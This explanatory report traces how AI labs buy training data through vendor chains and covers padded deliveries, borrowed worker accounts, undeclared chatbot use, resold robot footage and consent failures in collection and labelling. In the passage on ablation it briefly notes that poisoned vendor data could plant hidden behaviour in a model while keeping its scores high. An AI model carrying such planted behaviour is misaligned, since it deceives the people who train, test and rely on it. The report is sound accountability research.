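# Data vendor chains and accountability for AI training data

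## How AI companies buy training data

Training data is the text, images, sound and video that an AI model learns from, along with the answers, rankings and corrections that people add to them. The companies that train models, called labs, gather some of this data themselves and buy a good deal more from data vendors, which are companies that collect, write, label or check training data for others.

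A vendor may do the work with its own staff or pass it to another firm, a website that hires freelancers by the task, or a recruiter in the country where the workers live. The sequence from the lab to the people who produced the data or appear in it is a vendor chain. The people at the far end are data workers, who record, write, label, rank or review data for pay, and data subjects, whose faces, voices, homes, messages or documents are in the data. Someone who sells recordings of her own voice is both a data worker and a data subject.

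### What each stage of training uses

A language model learns in stages, and each stage needs a different kind of data. In pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text and learns to predict what comes next. Nobody has to label the text, because the next word is the right answer. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), a disclosure form under the European Union's AI Act, the company trained that model on more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and more than a billion images. Some of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and some from pages that OpenAI's crawler gathered between about 2018 and the end of 2025.

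Labs take most of their training text from the open web, but they also buy some. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists commercially licensed datasets, private datasets from other third parties, and physical texts that the company acquired.

After pretraining, a model can continue a passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Teaching it to do so requires data workers, who write demonstrations, each a request with a good answer, for the model to imitate. Workers also compare several of the model's answers and mark the better ones, and the lab then trains the model to give answers that people prefer. *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer from the British campaign group Privacy International, describes this second technique, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anthropic writes in its system card for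 Claude Opus 5, the technical report released with the model, that it uses "data work platforms" to find workers who choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke the model into misbehaving.

Another form of reinforcement learning uses an automatic grader instead of a judge. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a program or filling in a spreadsheet. Software scores the result, and training reinforces what the model did in high-scoring attempts. For this kind of training, the lab buys an environment where the model can practise. Stephanie Palazzolo, in a column for The Information, describes startups that build replicas of applications such as Salesforce and Excel for this purpose. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), chief executive of the vendor Mercor, writes that Mercor bought one such startup, Deeptune, whose team had spent two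 years recreating hundreds of business applications. People still have to invent the tasks and decide what counts as success, so these products also depend on human judgment, though less directly.

Purchases therefore matter most in the later stages, where the volumes are small compared with the web text and each item takes someone time to produce. OpenAI acknowledges this in one line of its form, which says that "OpenAI and our vendors create data", for example with experienced professionals who produce samples of office work. Neither company names a supplier. On the form, companies need to name private third-party datasets only if they are publicly known, and both companies answered that this item did not apply. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's summary, found that the summary describes the data mostly at a high level and that Common Crawl is the only dataset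 it describes individually.

### Collection, annotation and two kinds of vendor

Vendors sell two services that are easy to confuse, collection and annotation. In collection, a vendor creates or obtains new material for the buyer, for example by recording speech, photographing kitchens or commissioning written conversations. In annotation, a vendor adds labels, rankings, corrections or scores to existing material. The difference matters for accountability because a collector chooses whose voice or kitchen ends up in the dataset, while an annotator works on whatever material is supplied and may know nothing about the people in it. Some jobs combine the two, as when a doctor writes a difficult medical question and then grades the model's replies.

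Vendors come in two main types. Silva's study for the Dutch research centre SOMO, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, distinguishes business process outsourcing firms from crowdwork platforms. Outsourcing firms such as Sama and TELUS Digital typically employ or contract workers and deliver a service to the client. Crowdwork platforms such as Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI offer tasks to a large pool of remote independent contractors. On many of these platforms, workers earn money per task, and only if the client approves the result.

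*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) notes that people supervise the work at outsourcing firms, whereas algorithms do much of the supervising on crowdwork platforms. Its survey of 81 data workers, most of them former content moderators in Kenya, reflects the outsourcing model, as 37 of the 67 who said where they had worked had done so only on site. On crowdwork platforms, according to Privacy International, software allots the tasks, times the worker and can return an unfinished task to the pool for someone else.

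Some companies are hard to classify as either outsourcing firms or microwork platforms. Silva counts Appen among the outsourcing firms, Privacy International treats it as a microwork platform, and Appen uses the term "contributors". A buyer cannot tell from the label who employs the workers or who keeps their records, and has to read the contracts.

Labs also organise the buying in different ways. Palazzolo reports that a central data team manages the vendors at OpenAI. Elsewhere, individual teams or even single researchers strike their own deals, and Anthropic has tried many startups. These smaller contracts run from hundreds of thousands of dollars to millions. A lab that buys in this scattered way may have to ask around internally before it can list its suppliers.

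Companies can also buy training data through cloud services. Amazon's Augmented AI service lets customers send tasks to Mechanical Turk, its crowdwork platform, which Amazon says has more than 500,000 contractors, or to outside vendors in its online marketplace. Silva found that Amazon checks these vendors' cybersecurity and whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements, but found no sign that it checks labour conditions.

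### A typical chain

Suppose a lab wants a thousand hours of everyday conversation in Swahili. It signs a contract with a tier-one vendor, where the tier is the vendor's position in the chain, counting from the lab. That vendor writes the instructions and checks the finished audio, but it has no staff in Tanzania, so it hires a subcontractor there. The subcontractor pays a recruiter to find speakers. One of these speakers, the data worker, records an evening's conversation at home with her mother and a neighbour, who become data subjects by being recorded.

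Instructions and money pass down this chain, and recordings pass up. Each tier can keep a share of the money. The recruiter knows the worker's name and perhaps her street. The subcontractor may have a phone number for payment, the tier-one vendor an identification code, and the lab a folder of audio files. The worker can disappear from the record without anyone lying, if each company passes on only what the next one asked for.

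Vendor chains vary in length. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes a short one, in which Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco with offices in Nairobi, supplied workers to train Meta's AI systems, including those in its Ray-Ban glasses. One worker told Arends that everything except time tracking ran on Meta's own software, so the outsourcing arrangement obscured how closely the workers were connected to Meta. *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, published by Tom's Guide, describes another chain, which was exposed by accident through a spreadsheet in an open Google Drive folder. The spreadsheet, reportedly written by the vendor Surge AI, listed which websites gig workers should use and avoid while helping to train Anthropic's Claude.

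Data work is harder to trace when it passes through more companies. The American union CWA writes that technology companies subcontract this work through long chains of suppliers and platforms. Arends adds that some contracts pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens, but she does not name any of these companies.

### The size and shape of the market

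Silva's study, which SOMO published in March 2026, is the most direct attempt to list who supplies whom. She reviewed media reports, trade union statements and company publications on Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and found that together these five buyers used at least 30 intermediary companies for data work. Amazon apparently used 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 had their headquarters in the United States, but the work was not necessarily done there. The business database Crunchbase listed almost 500 companies in the wider AI data collection and labelling sector.

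Silva calls the map "likely incomplete". Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used, and Scale AI did not confirm to SOMO that it worked for Amazon. The map can include only suppliers that journalists, unions or press officers have mentioned. Its totals are therefore best read as minimums, and Amazon may lead Google partly because more of its purchasing has become public.

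Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, starting from searches on 36 model developers. Their dataset links Scale AI to Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The extraction seems sound. Of 50 relationships they tried to check by hand, 45 matched the source on every field, and four of the other five had sources they could not check. But they warn that public documents omit private deals and that coverage is best close to the large developers, so even automated maps of this kind show tier one fairly well and the tiers beyond it poorly.

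Pidoux and colleagues started with firms where African data workers had worked. They identified 17, ten of which had active operations across 43 of Africa's 55 countries. Some firms described their business only as call-centre services, so a search for "data annotation" would miss them. Some workers whose contracts called them customer service representatives were annotating data.

Three estimates of the money involved each measure something different, and they differ by more than their dates can explain. Arends cites a forecast by Global Insight Services that puts the annotation and labelling market at $1.2 billion in 2024, while Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* puts the United States alone at $2.7 billion to $5.0 billion that year. Slator's *An Inside Look at the USD 9 Billion Market* estimates $9.3 billion for 2026, but counts datasets and the human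 work of evaluating and deploying models as well as labelling.

In July 2026, Cory Weinberg and Julia Hornstein reported in The Information, based on financial documents, that Mercor had $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

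Gross revenue is everything customers pay a vendor, before the vendor pays its workers. A Chinese summary of the same reporting, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), adds that about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, has also grown and now earns from AI training at a rate of nearly $1 billion a year. Mercor raised money at a valuation of $20 billion in November 2026. A few well-funded vendors do much of their business with a few very large buyers, while hundreds of smaller firms compete for contracts or work further down the chain.

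### Why labs outsource

Demand for data work is uneven, and a lab may need two thousand people for six weeks and then none. A vendor handles the hiring and dismissals. In 2024 Google ended a contract that brought in about 30% of Appen's revenue and said the work would go to "new suppliers"; Appen then cut at least 100 direct employees, as Silva recounts. Google also cut ties with Scale AI after Meta agreed to buy 49% of that company. Buyers with several vendors can switch like this at short notice.

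Labs also need skills that they do not have in house. Anthropic lists Basque, Breton and Korean among the languages in its training sources, and few companies employ Breton speakers to judge a model's answers. Labs need outside lawyers, doctors and engineers for the same reason. Cen and colleagues attribute the AI supply chain in general to such specialisation, since a firm that does one thing for many clients tends to do it more efficiently. Foody puts Mercor's network at more than five million experts, but that figure comes from a funding announcement and is not a count of those who work in a given month.

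Cost strongly influences how companies buy ordinary annotation. Privacy International reports that annotators in the United States might earn $10 to $25 an hour for a type of work that paid as little as $2 an hour in Kenya. According to Pidoux and colleagues, outsourcing firms often choose locations based on labour costs and historical ties, such as those between France and Madagascar.

Some observers think AI companies also outsource data work to distance themselves from legal risk. Silva describes avoiding responsibility as part of the purpose of outsourcing. When data workers went to court, Google and Meta denied being their employers and pointed to their vendors. In *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy*, Ahmad (2026) similarly argues that technology companies hand work that is hard to control and carries business risk to selected suppliers, and prefer large suppliers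 with reputations they can rely on. The court filings are consistent with a legal motive but do not prove it, because a company that had outsourced purely to save money would make the same defence if sued. Buyers can still set terms for outsourced work. Anthropic, for example, says that its procurement contracts contain standards for the wellbeing of crowd workers.

### Provenance and three questions

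Provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it, what they did to it and on what terms. It includes the chain of custody, which is the record of who held the data at each moment. Provenance is separate from quality. The Swahili recordings might be clear, fluent and correctly transcribed even if nobody at the lab could say whether the neighbour knew that a microphone was on.

A buyer can check whether a dataset's provenance has been preserved along the vendor chain by asking who gathered the data, from whom, and for what purpose. The first question covers the people who made the recordings or wrote the labels, as well as the company on the invoice. The second covers everyone who appears in the material and what they agreed to. The third needs two answers, because the use a recruiter described to a worker in Dar es Salaam may differ from the lab's eventual use of her recording,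 and several companies stand between the recruiter and the lab.

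## Who produced the data

A lab loses track of who produced its data when it cannot identify the person or machine that made a given item, such as a recording, a written answer or a choice between two answers.

It is usually fine for a lab not to know a worker's name. The lab seldom needs such details, and a vendor that sent it the names and phone numbers of ten thousand freelancers would expose those people to leaks. An identification code is enough, as long as someone in the chain can connect it to one real person. But a lab that has paid for legal answers needs to know that the worker exists, is the person the vendor tested, knows some law, and did not paste the answers from a chatbot. Vendors can lose track of any of these facts even when the code stays on the file.

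### An order for 100,000 questions and answers

Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a long article on China's data vendors, describes an order from a leading Beijing lab for 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming. The budget was 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000), or 50 yuan an item. The tier-one vendor kept nearly 40% and passed the work on at 30 yuan an item to a subcontractor in a provincial data park. The subcontractor split the job among campus agents and organisers of chat groups for part-time workers, and paid them 12 to 15 yuan an item. Students at low-ranked colleges did the work in their dormitories for 1.5 to 3 yuan an item.

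| Tier | Receives per item | Pays on | Keeps | Share of the lab's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier-one vendor | 50 yuan | 30 yuan | 20 yuan | 40% |
| Provincial subcontractor | 30 yuan | 12–15 yuan | 15–18 yuan | 30–36% |
| Campus agent or group organiser | 12–15 yuan | 1.5–3 yuan | 9–13.5 yuan | 18–27% |
| Student | 1.5–3 yuan | nothing | 1.5–3 yuan | 3–6% |

The people who did the work received between 150,000 and 300,000 of the 5 million yuan. At that price, they were very unlikely to be qualified. According to 投中网's *Kimi实习生开公司，估值快200亿了* (2026), a report on the same industry, lawyers, doctors and other professionals who do data work on the side earn 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour. At the lower rate, the lab's 50 yuan would have bought six minutes of a lawyer's time, and 3 yuan about 22 seconds.

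The story relies on unnamed sources. Z Finance credits it to the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人 (Guixingren) and identifies neither the lab nor any contractor. It says the order is real but places the subcontractor in Datong, Baoding "or" Pingdingshan, which sounds more like a description of a typical arrangement than of one specific contract.

*AI时代，数据标注员“仅会点鼠标”不够用了* (母, 2026) quotes Wen Xiuyan, who manages an annotation company in Nanjing. Wen says that when he joined the industry in 2016, an item could fetch several tens of yuan, and the employee who labelled it might get more than ten. Now an item seldom fetches more than 10 yuan, he says, and much of the work has moved to smaller cities, where teams of mothers at home and university students do some of it. His account supports what Z Finance reports about the people and prices at the end of the chain, but it does not confirm the middlemen's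 margins.

Other vendors pass on far more of their revenue. Mercor pays two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which left it a gross margin of 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 周 in *揭秘Mercor* (2026). 投中网 similarly puts the contractors' share in this business at 60% to 70%. The tier-one vendor in the Beijing order also paid 60% of its revenue to a contractor, but that contractor was another company. The share paid out doesn't show whether the money goes to people or to another firm, so a lab needs to ask its vendor about both.

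### What a spot check finds

Z Finance reports that labs can usually inspect only 3% to 5% of a delivery. Outsourcing firms therefore polish the first 5% of the items and use scripts to fill in the other 95%.

In an order of 100,000 items, 5,000 are polished and 95,000 are padded. If the lab inspects only the polished items, it finds no faults and accepts the whole order. A random sample of 5,000 from the whole order takes the same amount of work to inspect, and about 4,750 of its items should be padded.

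Because only one item in twenty is sound, even a tiny random sample would almost certainly reveal the padding. The chance that three randomly chosen items are all sound is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. Rarer faults need larger samples. If only 1% of the items were padded, the lab would have to read about 300 random ones to have a 95% chance of finding at least one padded item.

The trick works only if the vendor can guess which items the lab will read. Guessing is easy if reviewers start at the top of the file, if the vendor supplies the sample itself, or if the lab inspects the first delivery closely and later ones less carefully. A lab can defeat the trick with almost no extra effort by choosing the items itself, at random, from every batch. It is a little surprising that a lab spending 5 million yuan would neglect such a simple check, which is another reason to treat the story with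 some caution.

Random sampling also depends on the reviewer's ability to recognise padding. Spotting only one padded item in ten would be enough, since the reviewer would still find about 475 among the 5,000. But a reviewer without legal training might pass nearly all the fluent legal answers that a script can produce by calling a language model.

### The person behind the account

A buyer's confidence in the workers on a crowdwork platform depends heavily on the checks the platform makes when workers sign up. Outlier, which Scale AI owns, asks workers for a name, address, phone number, identity document and tax details. It pays according to local custom in each country, so an account registered in Canada earns more than one registered in Kenya.

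*Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated systems, found a market in such accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp. The reporters posed as an account holder and advertised for someone to do the work for 40% of the earnings. Six people in Kenya talked to them about the job. One showed them a Canadian account he had used the week before and said its owner gave him half the pay. Another said he had worked on an Italian account through a residential proxy, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from a home in the chosen country.

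Much of this evidence consists of screenshots and claims from people looking for customers, and some of the trade is fraud. The reporters paid $100 for an account they never received. The platform's checks sometimes work, since one man complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. The company did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it looks for fraud in workers' behaviour. Nobody has published an estimate of how much work passes through borrowed accounts.

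When someone works through a borrowed account, the vendor's records name a real, verified person who did not do the job. The work may still be good, since a mathematician in Nairobi may be better than the account holder in Toronto. But if the lab wanted Canadians to judge which of two replies sounds more polite, it has trained its model on someone else's sense of politeness.

Brand names add to the confusion. Besides Outlier, Scale AI owns Remotasks, an annotation platform that had a large operation in Kenya until it closed there in March 2024. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) cites an investigation which found that Kenyan workers on Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned it.

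Companies often run subsidiaries under other names, which makes it harder for outsiders to trace who produced the data. A lab's invoice may list Scale AI while the worker's payment history lists Remotasks, a Scale AI subsidiary, so neither the lab nor the worker could find the other by searching for the company they know. Scale AI can presumably match the records. A lab that asks a vendor to list its subcontractors may not learn about a subsidiary, because the vendor does not think of it as an outside company.

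### Machine output sold as human work

Even when the right person is logged in, they may be using a chatbot to write the answers. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. Using keystroke data and a program that detects machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. They studied one kind of task on one platform, so the figure is not an industry-wide rate.

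In *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, Dias (2026) describes Brazilians who checked posts and advertisements for Meta through the vendor Appen. They earned about $0.10 a post and had to assess 40 posts an hour, or one every 90 seconds, often on complicated subjects such as politics. With little time and poor guidelines, many turned to ChatGPT. Dias learned this by contacting workers directly and joining their online groups, but she does not estimate how many used ChatGPT.

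Vendors can make the same substitution on a larger scale. Z Finance cites a column by Jinyan Su, a researcher who works on the later stages of model training. Su writes that a few leading companies do hire experts, but that the many small start-ups sell almost nothing but synthetic (model-generated) data, which someone glances at, at most. She adds that some of these firms produce recordings of a model using a browser or a computer by opening free personal accounts with AI companies, so their costs are close to zero. This is one insider's impression, but the low cost makes it believable.

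Z Finance also describes a trade in reasoning traces, the long step-by-step working that a model writes before it answers. Vendors use scripts and many accounts to collect traces from the strongest foreign models, clean up the formatting, have people check a sample and sell the result as advanced reasoning data. The buyer then trains on the output of a rival's model, perhaps without knowing which one.

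硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that some vendors get experts to endorse synthetic data. A lab that checked the record of who produced the data would find a real, qualified expert, and would be more misled than if the record had no name.

Labs generate plenty of synthetic data themselves, and it is not bad in itself. Annotation companies openly use software too. 母 reports that labelling an image used to take a worker five minutes and now takes one, because a program draws the boxes and the worker corrects them. Sun Chao, who runs a data company in Xuzhou, says that automation can replace about 85% of the labour in mature fields such as driving. "Human-annotated" can therefore describe anything from labels a person made from scratch to a program's guesses that a person looked at quickly.

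The harm comes from workers not declaring that they used a model. A lab pays doctors to grade its model's answers because it wants to learn where doctors disagree with the model. If another model does the grading, the lab learns where two models disagree, and may describe the result as expert feedback. If the worker used the lab's own chatbot, training will reinforce habits the model already had.

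### Recordings sold more than once

A copied recording has a human producer, but later buyers may be unable to trace that person. *数采商眼里的具身智能* (黄, 2026), an investigation for the Chinese business magazine Caijing, covers the trade in robot training data. Robots have no equivalent of the web's text to learn from, so the companies that train them buy videos that ordinary people record with wearable cameras while tidying, cleaning and carrying things.

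Huang's main source is a trader with the pseudonym Laotai, whose company manages more than a thousand of these workers in small Chinese towns. He hands out recording devices to housekeeping firms, labour agencies and crowdwork teams, which subcontract further until the devices reach people who wear them at work. Anyone in this chain can copy the memory card before delivery. To prevent this, Laotai developed a headset that uploads video straight to the cloud and keeps nothing on the device.

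Collection teams found ways around such measures. Some put a second camera next to the one the client required. Others strapped two phones together with a rubber band, so one recorded for the client and the other for the team. For a while, some had workers wear several companies' devices at once, but the headsets were too heavy and the cameras filmed each other.

Buyers also resell recordings. Laotai's contracts usually forbid it, but he says he cannot enforce the ban: "You sell it once, he can sell it five times." One robot maker that was preparing to go public told him outright that it would resell the data it bought for income. Traders also buy recordings from one another and recombine them for the next customer. People in the trade call recordings of unclear origin and ownership "black data".

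A low price can suggest that a seller is reselling a copy, since the seller then has no worker to pay for the recording. Laotai pays shops in small towns at least 30 to 35 yuan for each hour of recording, and finds that workers in Southeast Asia cost about the same once agencies have taken their cut. Yet some sellers offer an hour of video for 3 to 5 yuan. Laotai thinks most of these offers cannot come from properly organised collection, because they would not cover the worker's wage.

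A low price is still only a warning sign. 黄 also reports that some sellers pass off blurry, freely available foreign footage as their own, and that pay can fall very low at the end of a long chain. In one example, data that sold for 120 yuan an hour went through five or six middlemen, which left 5 yuan for recording it in a village. That is about 4% of the price, close to the students' share in the Beijing order. In a chain of two or three layers, the worker received 20 to 30 yuan out of 50. 凤凰网科技's *机器人训练数据被曝反复转卖，来源不明数据低至每小时3元* (2026), a summary of the investigation, cautions that the quoted prices cover different sources and delivery terms and are not a single market price.

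Laotai has an interest in blaming rivals who undercut him, but his frankness about his own conduct makes him more credible. He admitted signing a contract worth several million yuan with a robot company in which one side bought hardware, the other bought data, and neither delivered anything. The accounts recorded a purchase of data that nobody had produced.

The first company to buy a recording from Laotai can ask him who made it. By the fifth sale, the seller has never met the person whose hands are shown stacking shelves in the video. Whether that worker consented to the later sales is a separate question.

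### Judging vendors by their results

Buyers have taken steps against these problems, and many would say they can judge data by how it affects the model, whoever made it. According to 黄, some robot makers now use an algorithm before they buy to check whether the recordings on offer duplicate those they already have. Most pay only after inspecting a sample or the whole batch. 投中网 reports that clients inspect deliveries repeatedly and may reduce or cancel orders if the data falls short.

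Labs that train language models also use ablation, which means training a model with and without one vendor's data and comparing the scores. Z Finance and 硅星人 report that Chinese labs now do this and blacklist vendors whose data turns out to be poor. Ablation would probably have exposed the Beijing order, because 95,000 items of filler are unlikely to teach a model much law or medicine. It also measures the data's effect on the model, which labs care about most, and a vendor cannot pass it just by polishing the first few thousand items.

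Neither test identifies the producer, however. A duplicate check finds only copies of recordings the buyer already has, so it will not detect a stolen copy for the first lab that buys one. The check may also miss footage from the second phone, which is a separate file shot from a slightly different angle, unless the algorithm can match different views of the same scene.

Ablation can also miss machine-made data. Reasoning traces copied from a stronger model may well raise the score, and the vendor would then pass as a supplier of excellent human work. Ablation could miss hidden behaviour planted in the model too, because whoever planted it would take care to keep the model's ordinary scores high.

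The scores are less reliable than they look. Z Finance says that labs often judge a batch by looking it over or trying it on a very small model, and that one lab may call a batch good while another finds it useless. Some vendors also publish a difficult benchmark and then sell data that closely matches it. A model trained on that data will score better on the benchmark, even if it hasn't improved at other tasks.

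Resale can also distort estimates of how much each vendor's data contributes. Suppose two vendors sell a lab the same recordings, which raise its model's score from 60 to 64. If the lab removes one vendor's data, the score stays at 64 because the other copy remains, so neither vendor appears to contribute anything. Removing both copies lowers the score to 60. If the lab instead tests each vendor's data alone, both appear to add four points, and the lab pays twice for the same recordings.

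A blacklist covers only the companies the lab knows about. If the padding came from a subcontractor in Baoding, the lab can drop its tier-one vendor, but the same subcontractor can take work from the replacement.

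## Whose data was collected, and with what consent

A lab may know who made a recording and still not know whether the people in it agreed to its use. The lab loses track of consent when nobody in the vendor chain can show that those people agreed to let this lab use the recording in this way, though they may have agreed to something else. The neighbour in the Swahili example might have nodded at the microphone on the kitchen table, but that doesn't mean she would let a company in California train a speech model on her voice.

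### What people need to know before they agree

Someone deciding whether to hand over data needs to know who will receive it, what they will do with it, how long they will keep it and how to withdraw it. In a chain like the one for the Swahili recordings, different parts of this information can get lost at each hand-off.

| Hand-off | What tends to go missing | How it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker to recruiter | Purpose | The recruiter can describe the task, but may not know what the lab is building |
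| Recruiter to subcontractor | A way to withdraw | The subcontractor gets the audio without the speaker's name or signed form |
| Tier-one vendor to lab | Recipient | The lab wants its name kept secret, so the form names only the vendor |
| Lab to outside annotators | Recipient | People whom the form never mentioned now listen to the recording |
| Any hand-off that makes a copy | Time limit | Each company follows its own deletion schedule, or has none |

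A consent form cannot name every company that will handle the data, because a vendor may hire new subcontractors later. It can still describe the recipients, for instance as contract workers in other countries who will look at the pictures. A sensible test is whether the missing information would have changed people's decision to consent. Many people would care that strangers will look at a photograph of their bedroom, but few would care which cloud service stores it.

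### Collecting data for a distant client

In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that temporary workers were scanning black people's faces for Google, including those of homeless people in Atlanta. Google had hired the recruitment firm Randstad, which sent the workers out with phones. According to Fortune (2019), the workers offered $5 gift cards to people who would fill in a demographic survey and play a "selfie game", with tasks such as following a dot on the screen. They did not make clear that the phone was capturing images to train a facial recognition algorithm. People who think they are playing a game have no reason to ask who will keep the pictures or how to get them deleted.

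Recruiters may also have targeted people who would find it hard to turn the money down. According to The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People*, one unnamed contractor told the Daily News that workers in California had instructions to find homeless people and students, because a $5 card would probably attract them. Another unnamed source said that Randstad had sent a team to Atlanta to focus on black homeless people, and that no Google manager was present when Randstad gave the order. If these accounts are right, a better consent form would not have solved the problem.

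Google's executives replied to the city that they wanted a feature that "works across different skin tones and face shapes". This is a good reason to photograph people with darker skin, but it is unrelated to what the workers told them. Google suspended the project and had to investigate Randstad, its own vendor, to find out what the workers had said to people on the street.

404 Media's *Google Contractor Pays Parents $50 to Scan Their Childrens' Faces* describes a project in which TELUS, the Canadian company behind the outsourcing firm TELUS Digital, advertised for parents and paid them to film their children in hats and sunglasses. TELUS said it was working for Google. Parents had to make 11 short videos of a child aged 13 to 17, and the child had to show identification on a call with TELUS staff (iPhone in Canada, 2024). The videos captured features such as eyelid shape and skin tone.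 Biometric Update's *To grow biometric datasets, Google and Telus will pay $50* gives the purpose as age verification.

These parents knew the client and had some idea of the use. But the parents, not the children whose faces went into the dataset, signed and took the money. A 13-year-old who objects five years later would have to find out what her parents agreed to, and with whom. In a separate advertisement, *Parent Safety Contributor*, TELUS Digital promises to use a child's email address only for that research task and not to store the images it uses for verification. These promises limit how particular items are used and how long they are kept, which makes them more useful than a general assurance about privacy.

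Dias found other projects that gave workers no such information. In 2024, one paid people in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico for images of children from newborns to 17-year-olds. They earned between $2 and $20 for ten videos of a child doing something ordinary, like kicking a ball or blowing out candles. Another project required ten photographs and ten five-second videos of identity documents, such as passports and gun licences, against different backgrounds. Americans received $25 for the set, Brazilians $9, and Indians, Filipinos and Mexicans $7. Neither project named a client. Dias does not say outright which platform hosted them, but she put her questions about them to Appen, which did not answer.

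In an account published by the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, Dias describes how she identified the clients of such projects. She and a colleague joined dozens of workers' groups on WhatsApp, Telegram and Facebook, and followed the conversations until they recognised the projects behind the code names. Workers who knew only a project's code name could not have told a child's family where the videos were going.

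### Sending data out for labelling

iRobot, Meta and OpenAI gathered data directly from people who used their products, then gave it to outside workers to label or rate. The users knew which company they were dealing with. Many did not know that strangers would look at their data.

#### iRobot's test vacuums

In December 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that images taken inside people's homes by test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner had ended up on social media. One showed a woman on the toilet and others showed a child. Eileen Guo, who wrote the story, told Marketplace that the vacuums sent images from testers' homes to iRobot's servers and iRobot shared them with companies such as Scale AI for labelling. Gig workers in Venezuela, who labelled the images in 2020, posted at least 15 of them in online groups where they discussed their work.

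iRobot replied that the images came from paid collectors and employees who had signed consent agreements, and not from customers. It would not show the agreements to the magazine, but testers did. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) examines several of these forms. The main one, about 1,300 words long, had testers acknowledge that iRobot might use their images for "internal training, including machine learning and object detection". It promised that iRobot would vet outside vendors and hold them to strict confidentiality. Nowhere did the forms say that people would look at the images.

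The agreement therefore described the purpose of the data collection fairly well but the recipients poorly. An engineer would probably guess that humans label images for object detection. One tester who worked in IT said he had understood this and thought iRobot had handled the disclosure responsibly. Another had skimmed the terms and missed the part about sharing video with third parties, which he said would have made him hesitate. Several Americans did not know that their data would leave the country. The form warned only testers outside the United States about processing abroad.

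These testers, nearly a dozen, contacted the magazine after reading about the leak, so they were probably unhappier than most testers. iRobot's spokesperson said the company could not be sure that these testers had taken part in the project in question, and that tests which collected images for annotation had their own terms. Those terms would answer the main complaint if they mentioned human labellers, and iRobot could settle the matter by publishing them.

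iRobot and Scale AI were firmer about the leak itself, and both said that sharing the images on social media broke their agreements, according to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022). iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI and notified the people in the 15 images. But a tester who would never have let strangers see her bathroom had a grievance even if the workers had kept the images confidential.

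#### Meta's glasses

In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that Sama's workers in Kenya were reviewing footage from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. Workers told the newspapers that they had seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording," one worker said, as quoted by Fortune (2026).

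Some wearers may not have known they were recording. The glasses capture an image when someone asks Meta's assistant about what is in view. According to UploadVR, a site that covers virtual reality, the glasses can mistake other sounds for "Hey Meta". An update that let people ask such questions more naturally also made accidental pictures much more likely. The glasses can also send video clips through a feature called Live AI.

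Accounts differ on what wearers had agreed to. Fortune attributes the footage to users who opted into sharing data for AI training, which would mean that they accepted the purpose and that the dispute is about whether they knew people would watch. But *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) reports that buyers who sued Meta in California in March allege that using the AI features is enough to send images to Meta, which then trains on them. If so, many wearers never made a choice about training at all. Meta, which had advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you", says it disagrees with the allegations and will fight them.

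Less than two months after the Swedish report, Meta ended its contract with Sama, which said 1,108 workers would lose their jobs. According to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, Meta said Sama had not met its standards, which Sama disputes, and a Kenyan workers' organisation alleges that Meta acted because the staff had spoken out. One former Sama worker told Arends that after the story appeared, the firm looked for whoever leaked the information and threatened to "deal with" them. Whatever Meta's reason, workers at its next vendor may hesitate to tell anyone what they see.

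#### Project Lily

Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, a 404 Media article based on leaked documents, that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises several possible replies. The contractor may see the whole conversation, and sometimes a summary of the user's past ChatGPT use and where they may live. In some of the prompts Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT not to share the contents.

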